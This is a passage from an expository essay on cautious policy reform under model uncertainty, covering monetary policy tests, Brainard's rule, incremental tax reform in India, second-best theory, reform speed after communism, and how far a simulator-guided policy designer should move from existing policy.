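| 1/3 for 48 months | 2.07 | 1.61 | 0.16 | −0.63 |
| 8 for 4 months, then none | 5.34 | 0.22 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| 2/3 for 48 months, with more similar regimes | 4.54 | 3.32 | 0.02 | −0.06 |

The shocks in the first and third rows have the same total, but only the steady ones cause lasting forecast errors. Months of slightly fast money growth persuade people that the regime has changed, and their confidence in the old one falls to 4%. This change in beliefs lowers output by nearly 4%, which cancels the boost that a linear model would predict. The huge four-month burst also convinces people that the regime has changed, but they change their minds once it stops. The forecast would therefore be poor for those first months but fairly good four years ahead.

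Steady shocks stand out because they add up faster than random ones. If every shock had the same lasting effect, $n$ monthly shocks of 2/3 would add up to $2n/3$, while random shocks would typically add up to about $\sqrt{n}$. The ratio, $\tfrac{2}{3}\sqrt{n}$, reaches 2 after nine months and 4.6 after 48, close to the 4.53 in the table.

The statistic also gives false alarms. It is above 5 for prices in the third row, although changed beliefs hardly affect prices there. In the last row, the two regimes resemble periods of US history, with money growth of 6.4% and 9.4% a year. The steady shocks raise prices by 19% and output by 4%, but people see no reason to think that the regime has changed. Leeper and Zha acknowledge that the statistic can also miss a change in beliefs when people are not firmly convinced of the existing regime, because a small intervention may then change their minds.

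The size of the intervention the Fed could safely have made therefore depends on how different people thought the alternative regimes were. Leeper and Zha found that the economy's responses to policy shocks were stable across several parts of their sample. They conclude that after 1959 the US had either one regime or several that were too similar to tell apart. But they note that many observers attribute the fall in inflation in the 1980s to a change in the Fed's behavior.

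### The Fed's choice in October 1990

When the Fed's rate-setting committee met on 2 October 1990, it expected a mild downturn, and events in the Middle East had made oil prices uncertain. One member wanted to cut rates immediately, and three objected to the committee's leaning toward cuts. Leeper and Zha used data up to September to compare the path the Fed then took with a tighter one.

| | Actual path | Tighter path |
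|---|---|---|
| Funds rate, October to January | 8.11%, falling to 6.91% | 8.70%, rising to 8.95% |
| Shocks needed, in standard deviations | 0.5, 0.1, −0.7, −0.7 | 2.3, 1.7, 1.0, 0.9 |
| Statistic for output | 0.10 | −0.69 |
| Statistic for prices | 0.19 | −1.49 |
| Statistic for unemployment | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| Chance that output falls in 1991 | 27% | 53% |
| Chance of inflation below 5.5% in both 1992 and 1993 | 36% | 57% |

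Both paths pass the test, but the tighter one roughly doubles the chance of a recession in 1991 and makes low inflation much more likely. Leeper and Zha use this result to argue that policymakers who stay within the limit still have choices that matter.

The squares of the shocks in the actual path add up to 1.24, so $Z$ cannot exceed 1.11 and the path would pass under any pattern of effects. For the tighter path the limit is 3.16, so whether that path passes depends on the model's estimate of how quickly the effects of a shock build up and fade.

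A forecast can be wrong even when the intervention is modest. The Fed cut rates, and inflation fell to 3% by 1992, although the model had given only a 36% chance that it would stay below even 5.5%. Output and unemployment in 1991 and 1992 came very close to the forecasts for the tighter path, which the Fed did not take. A recession had already begun in July 1990, but nobody at the meeting knew that. The test guards against people changing their behaviour in response to a policy change, but not against other errors in the model.

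### Brainard's rule

Leeper and Zha let policymakers choose the size of a decision within the limit. The classic argument for choosing a small one is in Brainard's *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967), and it doesn't depend on people's beliefs about the regime.

Suppose a central bank wants to lower inflation by $y$ points, and raising its interest rate by one point lowers inflation by $a$ points. The bank doesn't know $a$ exactly, only that it has mean $m$ and variance $v$. If it raises the rate by $x$, the expected squared miss is

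$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - a x)^2\big] = (y - m x)^2 + v x^2.$$

The first term is the miss on average, and the second is the uncertainty about the result, which grows with the size of the move. At the best setting, the derivative $-2m(y - mx) + 2vx$ is zero, so

$$x = \frac{m\,y}{m^2 + v}.$$

A bank that was sure of the effect would choose $y/m$, which is larger. With $m = 1$, $v = 0.5$ and $y = 3$, the best move is 2 points instead of 3. Moving by 3 hits the target on average, but the expected squared miss is 4.5. Moving by 2 leaves inflation one point too high on average but reduces the expected squared miss to 3, compared with 9 for doing nothing.

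"No action" in this model means $x = 0$, where the uncertain effect adds no risk. If the modeller defines $x$ as a change from the existing policy, no action means keeping that policy, whose results the bank has already seen. But if the modeller defines $x$ as the level of a tax, the same formula pulls the tax toward zero, even in a country with decades of experience with a 37% rate and no experience without the tax.

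When $x$ is a change from the existing policy, the term $vx^2$ is a divergence penalty with a fixed anchor. It has the same form as the squared-distance penalty in the earlier top-rate example, where the modeller simply chose the penalty's strength. In Brainard's model, the strength $v$ is the variance of the effect, which a modeller can at least try to estimate.

Brainard's rule is weaker than a trust region, however, because it doesn't cap the size of a move. If the target is ten times larger, so is the move. The rule also assumes that $m$ is right. In the example, it cuts every move by a third, so if the simulator leaves out emigration, the resulting mistake is smaller but not corrected.

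*Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends the argument to repeated decisions and finds that gradual adjustment is best. In the simplest case, the policymaker covers the same fraction of the remaining distance to the target each period. If the fraction is two-thirds and the target is 3, a setting that starts at 0 would move to 2, then 2.67, then 2.89. Here the anchor moves, because each step starts from the previous setting.

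In 1994 the Fed began gradually raising the funds rate, by three percentage points within a year, to head off inflation. Leeper and Zha (2002), in *Empirical Analysis of Policy Interventions*, see the episode as an example of the caution Brainard recommended. In February, a rise from 3% to about 4% by May looked sufficient. By April, three months of new data pointed to higher inflation, and in the model, the rate needed to rise to about 4.5% by August. Most of these increases were the Fed's usual response to the economy, so the shocks were small and no statistic exceeded 0.54 in absolute value.

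Brainard's formula doesn't really explain this caution, though. Leeper and Zha attribute it to uncertainty about future disturbances to the economy. In the formula, a disturbance unrelated to the effect of policy adds the same amount to the expected miss at every policy setting, so it leaves the best move unchanged. The Fed had reason to move in steps because it could wait for news and adjust.

### When uncertainty calls for a larger move

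Doing less is safer in Brainard's model because all the uncertainty is about the effect of acting. If the bank is uncertain about what happens when it does *not* act, doing more can be safer. *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (Söderström, 2002) shows that a central bank unsure how persistent inflation is may do best to respond more strongly. Uncertainty about the other parameters in the model weakens the best response, as Brainard's rule implies.

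A simplified case with two periods shows why. Suppose inflation is $s$ points too high, and the bank knows that a move of $x$ will reduce the excess to $s - x$. A share $\rho$ of what remains carries over to the next period, and the bank knows only that $\rho$ has mean $r$ and variance $w$. If moving the interest rate has a cost of $kx^2$, the expected loss and the best move are

$$(1 + r^2 + w)(s-x)^2 + k x^2, \qquad x = s\,\frac{1 + r^2 + w}{1 + r^2 + w + k}.$$

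The variance $w$ now multiplies the inflation that the bank leaves in place, so more uncertainty means a larger move. With $s = 3$, $r = 0.5$ and $k = 1.25$, the best move is 1.5 points if the bank knows $\rho$, and 1.64 if $\rho$ has a variance of 0.25. The effect disappears if there is no penalty for moving the rate, because the bank then removes all the excess inflation whether or not it knows $\rho$.

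*Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) traces this exception to a 1979 paper by Craine and says that later work confirmed it in more complex models. *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence* (Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen, 2024) applies the idea to the euro area. It finds that high uncertainty about wages, profits and prices calls for raising interest rates earlier, as insurance against inflation that lasts longer than expected.

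The same reasoning probably applies to an epidemic with an unknown growth rate, since infections multiply at that rate during any delay. It seems less relevant to a stable tax system, where keeping the existing schedule usually gives familiar results.

Giannoni (2002), in *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?*, reaches a similar conclusion by preparing for the worst case. He was responding to commentators who used Brainard's argument to defend interest-rate rules close to the Fed's existing behaviour. In his model, the bank follows a *Taylor rule*, which sets the interest rate according to inflation and the gap between actual and normal output. The bank's loss grows with swings in inflation, output and the interest rate. It knows only ranges for how strongly spending responds to interest rates and prices respond to output, and it chooses the rule with the smallest loss under the worst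 values in those ranges.

The robust rule generally responds more strongly to inflation and output than the best rule for known values. The worst case for the bank is an economy in which both responses are strong, because disturbances then cause large swings. Policy is also more powerful in such an economy, but the bank doesn't use that power fully because it dislikes moving the interest rate. With Giannoni's estimates, the best interest-rate change offsets about 96% of a disturbance in the baseline economy and 99% in the worst one.

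This result depends on the persistence of disturbances. In the baseline, 35% of a disturbance carries over to the next period. By Giannoni's formula, the worst case stays the same until that share reaches about 57%. The result also requires that the bank dislike interest-rate swings, because otherwise it would offset every disturbance completely whether or not it knew the economy. The model assumes that people look ahead, that the bank commits to its rule, and that the true economy lies within the stated ranges.

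Those ranges cover how strong the modelled responses are, so they don't protect against a response the model omits. Unlike the method of Petrik and colleagues, Giannoni's criterion also doesn't compare the new rule with the old one, so the new rule could do worse in the country's actual economy.

### From single decisions to whole rules

The modesty test covers a few months of unusual decisions under an existing rule, and Leeper and Zha explicitly set aside the question of replacing the rule. McKay and Wolf (2021), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, argue that data from the old rule can answer that question if the data include enough different kinds of policy shock. These include immediate surprises and announcements that the bank will depart from its rule at some later date.

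The argument requires that people care only about the present and expected future path of the interest rate, and not about why the central bank chose it. Then, if a combination of immediate and announced shocks to the old rule produces the same expected path as a new rule would, people will behave as they would under the new rule.

McKay and Wolf illustrate this with a standard model in which spending depends on interest rates and prices depend on spending. The following numbers are invented. The existing rule sets the interest rate at twice inflation, and the proposed rule at three times. Rising costs add 3 points to inflation now and 4 points next period, before any policy response. Raising the interest rate by one point for one period lowers spending by one point, and each point of lost spending lowers inflation by half a point.

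| Policy | Inflation now | Inflation next period | Interest rate now | Interest rate next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rule | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| New rule | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Existing rule, with both shocks announced at the start | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Existing rule, with a new surprise each period | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

In the third row, the bank sets the rate 1.2 points above what its usual rule prescribes now and announces that it will set it 1.6 points above next period. The results exactly match those under the new rule. An economist could calculate the two shocks from their measured effects under the old rule, without knowing the model's equations.

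The last row uses an older method, which applies a new surprise each period so that the interest rate is always three times inflation. This method gets current inflation wrong because nobody expects the tougher policy to continue. McKay and Wolf cite Leeper and Zha's paper as an application of the method, which helps explain why Leeper and Zha restrict themselves to interventions that don't change beliefs.

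The full argument needs evidence on a different kind of shock for each period that matters, which is far more than anyone has. McKay and Wolf use two published series of monetary policy shocks, one with short-lived effects on interest rates and the other with more gradual effects, and choose the combination that comes closest to the new rule. When they studied a fall in investment productivity, combinations of the two shocks imitated several rules quite accurately, including a Taylor-type rule and a target for total spending in the economy, but could not imitate a fixed interest rate well.

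Given a measure of what the central bank wants, the same evidence also identifies the best rule. This amounts to a policy designer that works from measured responses and needs no complete simulator. But it has several conditions:

- The old and new rules must each lead to a single outcome.
- The bank's decisions must not reveal private information about the economy, because people would then care about the reasons for an interest-rate change as well as the change itself.
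- The new rule must leave the economy's long-run resting point unchanged, so the method suits a different response to recessions better than a new inflation target.
- Effects must be linear, so that a shock ten times as large has ten times the effect.

Most permanent tax reforms would fail the long-run condition. The linearity condition would be just as serious a problem for large changes. In the earlier top-rate example, a straight line through the simulated revenue around a 37% rate would predict revenue of about 80 at an 85% rate, roughly three times the real figure.

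## Piecemeal tax reform and incrementalism

Most officials who set taxes or benefits have nothing like the Fed's decades of monthly data on small departures. The political scientist Lindblom (1959) gave a reason for them to prefer small changes still. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, he argued that officials do better to compare a few policies close to the current one than to look for the best possible policy. Economists later developed a similar idea into a way to calculate which small tax changes would raise welfare. Both approaches work poorly when a reform helps only if it is large.

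### Comparing a few nearby policies

Lindblom's example is an official in charge of policy on inflation. In practice, the official aims to keep prices level, makes some allowance for employment, and compares a few options that differ slightly from current policy. Lindblom thought nobody could really do a full analysis, which would start by listing every relevant value, such as full employment, business profits and the safety of small savings, and working out how much of one is worth how much of another. The official would then have to compare every possible policy, from central control of all prices to a completely free market, and choose the one with the highest total.

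A program that designs policy by scoring millions of tax schedules on one measure of welfare is using roughly the method Lindblom rejected. It can make comparisons that no official could, which removes part of his objection. But his other reasons for staying close to current policy don't depend on computing speed.

One reason to change policy in small steps is that past steps show what another step of the same kind will probably do. Travelwest's *Incrementalism or muddling through* (2020), a summary of Lindblom's argument, adds that officials know this history intimately and outsiders don't, so each side can talk intelligently and still find the other unsatisfactory. Another reason is that small changes require fewer value judgements. An official choosing between two similar budgets only has to decide whether slightly lower unemployment is worth slightly higher inflation, starting from today's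 levels, rather than what employment is worth in general.

People can also agree on a small change without agreeing on why they want it. In Lindblom's example, liberals in the US Congress supported an extension of old-age insurance because they wanted stronger welfare programmes, and conservatives supported it because they wanted unions to demand fewer private pensions. Finally, a small mistake is easy to correct, and officials usually discover it before they take the next step. Under Lindblom's method, a new policy therefore becomes the reference point for further changes only after people have lived under it.

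He admitted in the same article that officials who work this way may overlook excellent policies, and forgo the gains from them, simply because no chain of small steps suggests them.

### The critics, and Lindblom's defence

The political scientist Yehezkel Dror replied in 1964 that small steps make sense only if current policy works tolerably well and if neither the problem nor the available remedies are changing quickly. A new epidemic meets neither condition. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni objected in 1967 that policies reached by bargaining favour the groups with the most power and neglect those without organizations to speak for them.

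Lindblom tried to answer the point about power in advance. *Assessing incrementalism* describes his claim that every important interest has a "watchdog", so bargaining among many groups can protect more values than a single planner could keep in mind. But some interests have no watchdog, and because the existing policy is the result of earlier bargaining, small reforms let the winners of that bargaining keep most of their gains.

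In *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), Lindblom conceded that power is very unequal and that business has particular advantages. He doubted that central planning would escape the same influences. He also accepted that someone should speculate about distant alternatives, since this can suggest which way the small steps should go.

He rejected the charge that small steps never lead to large change, arguing that the speed of change depends on how often the steps come as well as on their size. Moving a tax rate two points every year changes it by 20 points in a decade, more than a single 15-point reform would. He blamed slow change in the United States on the many groups able to veto legislation, which block large reforms as well as small ones.

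*Incrementalism*, a later assessment, finds that Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning has held up well. His strategy has nearly disappeared as a coherent method, but its separate rules of thumb are thriving in many applied fields.

### Reforming a tax system that people already live under

*On the theory of tax reform* (Feldstein, 1976) contrasts reforming an existing tax system with designing one from scratch. Most optimal tax theory, including the Saez formula used as a benchmark for simulated tax planners, is about designing from scratch. A reformer changes a system that people have already planned around, which would be a reason for caution even if the simulator were perfect.

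Suppose ordinary bonds pay 6% and investors owe 30% tax on the interest, so they keep 4.2%. A tax-exempt bond that pays 4.20 a year then sells for 100. If the government abolishes the exemption overnight, the price falls to 70, because the bond must now yield 6% before tax like ordinary bonds. Owners who paid 100 lose 30% of their money, even though they never earned more after tax than other investors. If the government announces the change ten years ahead, the price falls only to about 80. Feldstein considered this kind of delay as a way to soften a reform.

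In the same journal issue, Rosen's *A methodology for evaluating tax reform proposals* (1976) used optimal-tax theory to score five proposed changes to the US tax system instead of designing a new one. The scoring still required an explicit measure of social welfare, as well as data from 1967.

### The cost of one more rupee

Ahmad and Stern (1984), in *The Theory of Reform and Indian Indirect Taxes*, look for small changes in sales and excise taxes that would raise welfare without reducing revenue. For each good, they calculate the social cost of raising one more rupee by taxing it.

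Suppose that raising one more rupee of revenue lowers welfare by 0.8 if it comes from the tax on good A and by 1.2 if it comes from the tax on good B. The government can cut the tax on B by enough to lose one rupee and raise the tax on A by enough to gain it back. Revenue stays the same, and welfare rises by 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4.

The cost for good $i$ is

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\sum_h \beta^h x_i^h}{X_i + \sum_k t_k\,\dfrac{\partial X_k}{\partial t_i}}.$$

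Here $x_i^h$ is the amount of good $i$ household $h$ buys, $X_i$ is the total everyone buys, $t_k$ is the tax on a unit of good $k$, and $\beta^h$ is the weight society puts on one more rupee for household $h$. The numerator is the harm from a small increase in the tax. If the price of rice rises by one rupee a kilo, a household that buys ten kilos loses about ten rupees, so a survey of purchases is enough to measure the harm. The denominator is the revenue the increase brings in after people adjust their purchases of every taxed good.

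Good B would have a cost of 1.2 if tax made up a third of its price and a 1% rise in price cut purchases by half a percent. A tax increase that costs buyers 1.20 rupees would then raise only 1 rupee, because people would buy less and the government would lose 0.20 rupees of the tax it used to collect. Good A would have a cost of 0.8 if its buyers lost exactly one rupee for each rupee raised, but each of their rupees counted as 0.8 because they are richer.

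Every term in the formula describes behaviour at the current taxes. To find the best tax system, an economist would also need to know what households would buy at prices they have never faced. Ahmad and Stern conclude that their results are probably more robust than calculations of the optimum because they depend on fewer assumptions.

However, the Indian data were less current than the theory requires. The taxes were those of 1979–80, but the household survey dated from 1973–74 and the estimates of how people respond to prices came from surveys between 1947 and 1971. Ahmad and Stern adjusted both to fit 1979–80 spending. They also assumed that sellers pass taxes on to buyers in full.

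### What the Indian data favoured

India taxed many inputs as well as finished goods, so Ahmad and Stern first worked out how much of each final price was tax. Taxes made up about 25% of the price of fuel and light, about 24% for clothing and about 1% for milk. Cereals received a net subsidy of about 5% of their price.

The table shows the cost of raising one more rupee from four of Ahmad and Stern's nine categories of goods. It combines their nine household groups into two, divided at monthly spending of 90 rupees per person.

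| Good | Cost to people spending under 90 rupees | Cost to people spending more | Total | Total if the richer group counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cereals | 0.61 | 0.42 | 1.03 | 0.82 |
| Milk | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Clothing | 0.31 | 0.93 | 1.25 | 0.78 |
| Fuel and light | 0.63 | 0.53 | 1.16 | 0.90 |

If everyone's rupee counts equally, taxing clothing does the most harm per rupee raised, and taxing cereals does nearly the least. Raising one rupee less from clothing and one more from cereals therefore gains about 0.21 rupees. But this also shifts tax from richer people, who pay most of a clothing tax, to poorer people, who pay most of a cereals tax. The change does harm overall once a rupee for the richer group counts for less than about 58% of a rupee for the poorer group.

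Ahmad and Stern vary the weights more smoothly. When a person who spends twice as much counts half as much, taxing cereals does more harm than taxing any other category except fuel and light, and clothing falls to third least harmful. When that person counts 1/32 as much, fuel and cereals are still the most harmful to tax, and clothing is second least harmful. A reformer who stays close to the existing taxes needs to know less about behaviour but must still decide how much the poor should count, and in India the direction of reform depended on that decision.

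To avoid choosing weights, Ahmad and Stern also looked for *Pareto improvements*, changes that help someone and make nobody worse off. They limited the change in revenue from any one good to one rupee in either direction. Within that limit, the government could collect an extra 0.32 rupees while leaving all nine household groups at least as well off. The reform would raise taxes on cereals, milk and meat, among other goods, and cut them on sugar, clothing and fuel. With 28 household groups instead of nine, the extra revenue fell to 0.21 rupees because the reform had to avoid harming more groups.

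They prove that if no change of this kind exists, some set of nonnegative weights makes the existing taxes satisfy the conditions for an optimum. When they solved for those weights with nine groups, the weight on the poorest group was about −126. If the model was right, the Indian taxes could therefore be optimal only for someone who wanted the poorest people to have less.

### A direction without a distance

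The one-rupee limits form a small trust region and determine the size of the reform. In the nine-group calculation that maximized revenue, seven of the nine goods moved by the full rupee. The calculation is linear, so limits of ten rupees would have given exactly ten times the gain. Ahmad and Stern acknowledge that their method does not determine how far to go. They see some advantage in this, because it leaves room to choose the size based on considerations missing from the model.

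In the two-good example, suppose that each rupee moved from B to A lowers B's cost by 0.01 and raises A's by 0.01. After 20 rupees the costs are equal and the reform should stop. The total gain is then 4, whereas extrapolating from the initial gain of 0.4 per rupee would have predicted 8. After 40 rupees the gain has disappeared. A tax office with data only from the starting point could estimate the initial gain per rupee, but not that the reform should stop at 20 rupees.

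Green and Sheshinski (1979) are more optimistic in *Approximating the Efficiency Gain of Tax Reforms*. They give two methods that use only local information and report very accurate estimates even for large tax changes, mainly in a model with capital and labour. The methods may be this accurate where people's responses change smoothly, but they would fail in the earlier top-rate example, because no measurement at 37% could detect the relocation and hiding that begin above 45%.

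Even a tiny step can also go in the wrong direction. To test their results, Ahmad and Stern replaced the estimated taxes with a uniform rate that raised the same revenue. This changed their estimates of how revenue responds to each tax by at most 14%, but no Pareto improvements remained. They thought it unlikely that Indian taxes were uniform, but they could not easily put a margin of error on their tax estimates.

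The grouping of households also mattered. In the search for the change that would most help the poorest group, going from nine groups to 28 reversed the recommended direction for six of the nine goods. The change that raised the most revenue was much more stable.

*The Reform and Design of Commodity Taxes*, a later study with Indian data, finds that the modeller's assumptions about tax evasion affect which tax changes appear to improve welfare. A small change limits the loss from a wrong assumption but can still reduce welfare, because a simulator can match today's economy closely and still be wrong about how welfare responds to tax changes.

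### Fixing one distortion at a time

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the *theory of the second best*, a general warning about partial reform. An ideal economy meets a list of conditions, such as prices that equal costs. If an actual economy can't meet one of them, meeting the others is in general no longer desirable, and removing one distortion while another remains may reduce welfare.

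Suppose a city subsidizes each bus trip by $1, and drivers pay nothing for the delay they cause others, which is worth $3 per car trip. Ending the subsidy eliminates 100 bus trips that cost an average of $0.50 more to provide than they were worth to passengers, which saves $50. But 60 of those passengers drive instead and cause delays worth $180. Removing the distortion therefore leaves the city $130 worse off.

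*Blueprints and Pathways* (Hettich and Winer, 1985) analyses partial tax reform as a second-best problem. A blueprint for an ideal tax system doesn't show that each step toward it is an improvement.

Small steps can still be justified despite this objection if the reformer counts all of their effects. Ahmad and Stern's formula already includes the revenue gained or lost on every other taxed good. They suggest treating any other gap between a price and the true social cost as an imaginary tax, so the delay caused by a car trip would enter as a tax of −3. The calculation would then show that raising bus fares does harm. But this correction requires knowing about the congestion. In a simulator that leaves out roads, the reform would look beneficial at any step size.

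### When every small step makes things worse

Even a correct calculation can leave a government stuck at a *local optimum*, a policy that any small change would make worse even though a better policy exists further away. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in a single night in 1967 because there was no safe way to switch gradually. At a local optimum for taxes, the social cost of raising another rupee of revenue is the same whichever good is taxed, so Ahmad and Stern's test would show no room for improvement even though a better tax system exists.

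This often happens when reforms depend on each other. Suppose a government is considering a system of bank reports, which costs 3 to run, and a tax on investment income, which costs 2 to collect and brings in almost nothing unless the reports exist. Together they produce a benefit of 10. If $a$ and $b$ are the fractions of each reform that the government carries out, the net gain is

$$-3a - 2b + 10ab.$$

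| Reports | Tax | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 |
| Full | None | −3 |
| None | Full | −2 |
| A quarter | A quarter | −0.6 |
| Half | Half | 0 |
| Full | Full | 5 |

If two reforms each lose money alone but together produce a gain of 5, a government that tries one at a time and keeps only what works will abandon both. Scaling down the whole package doesn't help, since it loses money until both reforms are more than half complete. A trust region that stops each reform at the halfway point therefore forgoes the entire gain.

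The example also weakens Lindblom's reply about speed. Frequent small steps add up to a large change only if the government continues after steps that look like failures. The case for continuing depends entirely on the 10, which measures how the two reforms work together, and a country that has tried neither has no data on that interaction. A simulator error could just as easily make an optimizer report such a benefit where none exists.

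### Gradual and rapid reform after communism

The largest real-world dispute about reform packages began around 1990, when communist countries started to replace central planning with markets. Some economists favoured a "big bang" that would introduce free prices, private ownership and open trade almost at once. Others wanted to introduce them in stages.

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The Transition to a Market Economy*, show how a partial reform can be worse than none. In their model, producers may sell to private firms at any price but to state firms only at the low official price. Inputs therefore go to private firms even when state firms value them more.

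A hypothetical example with two loads of timber shows the effect. A state factory values its first load at 20 and its second at 5, while a private builder values its first at 12 and its second at 11. The official price is 10.

| System | Who gets the timber | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Central plan | State factory gets both loads | 25 |
| Partial reform | Private builder gets both loads | 23 |
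| Free prices for everyone | One load each | 32 |

Under partial reform, the factory would pay more than 10 for its first load but isn't allowed to, so the builder outbids it for both loads.

Partial reform can work better than this if the state frees prices but still enforces delivery of one load to the factory. The builder then gets the other load, and the total is 32. China kept much tighter control of such deliveries than the Soviet Union did, and Murphy and colleagues use this difference to explain why partial reform did less damage in China. The harm came from relaxing one control while keeping another that depended on it, as with the bus subsidy.

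Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, argue for reforming in stages. In their model, nobody knows in advance how the reforms will turn out, so a government that starts with part of the package can learn from the results and loses less if it reverses course.

Suppose a full package has an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 12. Reversing the full package would cost 8 in total, so the government would reverse it if it failed, and the expected result of a big bang is (10 − 8)/2 = 1. Suppose instead that a first stage would reveal whether the package works, that reversing this stage would cost only 2, and that living through it costs $c$ either way. The expected result of going in stages is

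$$\frac{(10 - c) + (-2 - c)}{2} = 4 - c.$$

In this example, stages are better if $c$, the harm that Murphy and colleagues describe, is below 3. The 4 includes the value of being able to turn back. If everyone already knew that the package would succeed, that ability would be worth nothing, and the first stage would only add harm.

Dewatripont and Roland add that a gradual package may be easier to start, and that early reforms should create groups with a stake in the later ones. Firms may also invest more, because they have less reason to wait and see.

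Lindblom was right that vetoes block large changes, but they can also block small steps and allow a large one. *Economic reforms and political constraints* models a country where organized groups can veto reforms and the government cannot bind itself to future ones. Suppose farmers would lose 2 and manufacturers gain 5 from reform 1, and the reverse from reform 2. Both groups would accept the two reforms together, since each would gain 3. But if reform 1 comes first, the manufacturers will take their 5 and veto reform 2. The farmers foresee this and veto reform 1. Only far-reaching reform has any chance in such a country, which the paper offers as an explanation for radical reforms in several Latin American countries.

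The record supports parts of both arguments. According to Cornia and Popov, in *Transition and Institutions*, every former socialist economy except China and Vietnam suffered a severe recession at the start of its transition. In Eastern and Central Europe, output fell by 20 to 30% over three or four years. In most of the former Soviet republics in the Commonwealth of Independent States, it fell for seven years, to less than half its earlier level. Gradualists point to China and Vietnam, which grew rapidly while reforming in steps. Those who favor speed cite Poland, which reformed rapidly. Its output stopped falling in 1992 and then grew quickly.

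The Cato Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, compared the post-communist countries after 25 years. It reports that rapid reformers suffered less social harm, as measured by the Human Development Index, and ended up with better institutions than gradual reformers. Gradualists had argued that countries should build institutions before freeing their markets. The Cato Institute concedes that this argument cannot strictly be disproved, because no post-communist country tried that order.

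None of these comparisons isolates the effect of speed. China and Vietnam were poor, mostly rural countries whose governments stayed in control, while the Soviet state was collapsing as its reforms began. The countries that reformed fastest were often those closest to Western European markets, with leaders who wanted both a market economy and better institutions. They might have done well at a slower pace too.

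Merlevede and Schoors (2005), in *On the speed of economic reform*, simulate different reform speeds using relationships estimated from transition countries. They find that even a small probability of having to reverse the reforms is enough to make gradual reform the better choice.

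## How far to move, and when to move the anchor

Anyone setting a limit on how far a policy designer can move from the existing policy has to weigh the gains it would rule out against the risk that the designer will exploit the simulator's errors. If modellers can estimate how quickly those errors might grow with distance from the existing policy, simple arithmetic can balance the two.

### Choosing a width

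As an invented illustration, suppose that moving a distance $d$ from the existing policy brings a simulated gain of $4d - d^2/2$. The modellers believe that the simulator may overstate this gain by anything from zero to $3d^2/2$. The real gain is then at least

$$4d - \frac{d^2}{2} - \frac{3d^2}{2} = 4d - 2d^2.$$

| Distance moved | Simulated gain | Lowest possible real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
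| 1 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 7.5 | −6 |
| 4 | 8 | −16 |

Without a limit, the optimizer moves 4, which gains 8 in the simulator but could lose 16 in reality. A designer who wants the largest guaranteed gain moves 1 and gains at least 2. If the simulator is right, moving 1 gains 3.5, which is 4.5 less than moving 4 would have gained.

Moving twice the cautious distance eliminates the guaranteed improvement, while moving half that distance keeps three-quarters of it. So when the error bound is a guess, it is better to guess too high than too low. Similarly, in the lockdown simulator, halving the best penalty did far more damage than multiplying it by five.

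A designer can reasonably aim for something other than the best guarantee. If every overstatement in the range is equally likely, the average real gain is $4d - 5d^2/4$, which peaks at a distance of 1.6. A designer who wants to limit how far the result can fall short of the best available would move 2. That move gains 6 out of a possible 8 if the simulator is right, and nothing out of a possible 2 in the worst case, so the shortfall is 2 either way. The same facts can justify moving 1, 1.6 or 2, depending on how much the government minds making things worse.

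### When the simulator has the slope wrong

The calculation assumed that the overstatement grows with the square of the distance. Close to the existing policy, such an error is tiny compared with the gain, so the simulator correctly predicts the effect of a very small change. This assumption is plausible for a tax simulator fitted to years in which the top rate varied between 30% and 45%. But if a country's rate has always been 37%, a simulator could match its revenue exactly and still be wrong about what happens at 38%.

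Suppose the overstatement is $5d$ instead. The real result is then

$$4d - \frac{d^2}{2} - 5d = -d - \frac{d^2}{2},$$

which is a loss at every distance. Moving 1 loses 1.5, and moving 0.1 loses about 0.1. A narrower limit makes the loss smaller but can't turn it into a gain, so the only safe distance is zero. With a smaller slope error of $3d$, a move of 1 would still gain 0.5, because the simulator would at least have the direction right.

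Testing a policy change with a small step may not reveal that the change is in the wrong direction. At a distance of 0.1, the simulated and real results differ by only 0.5. If the outcome also fluctuates from year to year with a standard deviation of 1, the government could not distinguish the error from an ordinary bad year. At a distance of 1, the difference is 5, which would be obvious. To detect the error as clearly with the smaller step, the government would need about a hundred times as many observations.

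### Callander's model of policy search

In *Searching for Good Policies*, Callander (2011) models how far to move when people know only the results of policies they have tried. The model treats the link between policies and outcomes as a *Brownian motion*, a jagged random path. People know the path's average slope and how jagged it is, but they know its exact value only at policies they have tried. As policy moves away from those, the expected outcome changes steadily and the uncertainty grows.

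Callander (2008), in an earlier draft of *Searching for Good Policies*, works out the best first move. Suppose the existing policy's outcome is 5 units from the ideal. Each unit of movement is expected to improve it by 1 and adds 4 to the variance. If the loss is the square of the final miss, the expected loss from moving $d$ is

$$(5-d)^2 + 4d.$$

Staying put gives a loss of 25. Moving 5 units would reach the ideal on average, but the variance alone would produce a loss of 20. The best move is 3 units, which leaves an expected gap of 2 and gives a total loss of 16.

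With these numbers, staying put is best whenever the gap is 2 or less, because the first small step reduces the squared gap by twice the gap per unit moved but adds 4 per unit to the variance. Brainard's rule has no such threshold, because there the variance grows with the square of the move, so some small move is always worthwhile.

Callander's rule also differs from a trust region of fixed width because the best move is larger when the existing policy is worse. If the existing outcome were 10 units from the ideal, the best move would be 8.

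This depends on knowing the slope. If people think the slope is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the best move from a gap of 5 shrinks from 3 to 2.4, but the threshold for moving at all stays at 2. If the average slope were wrong, for instance because the simulator left out emigration, the model would give the wrong distance with no indication of the error.

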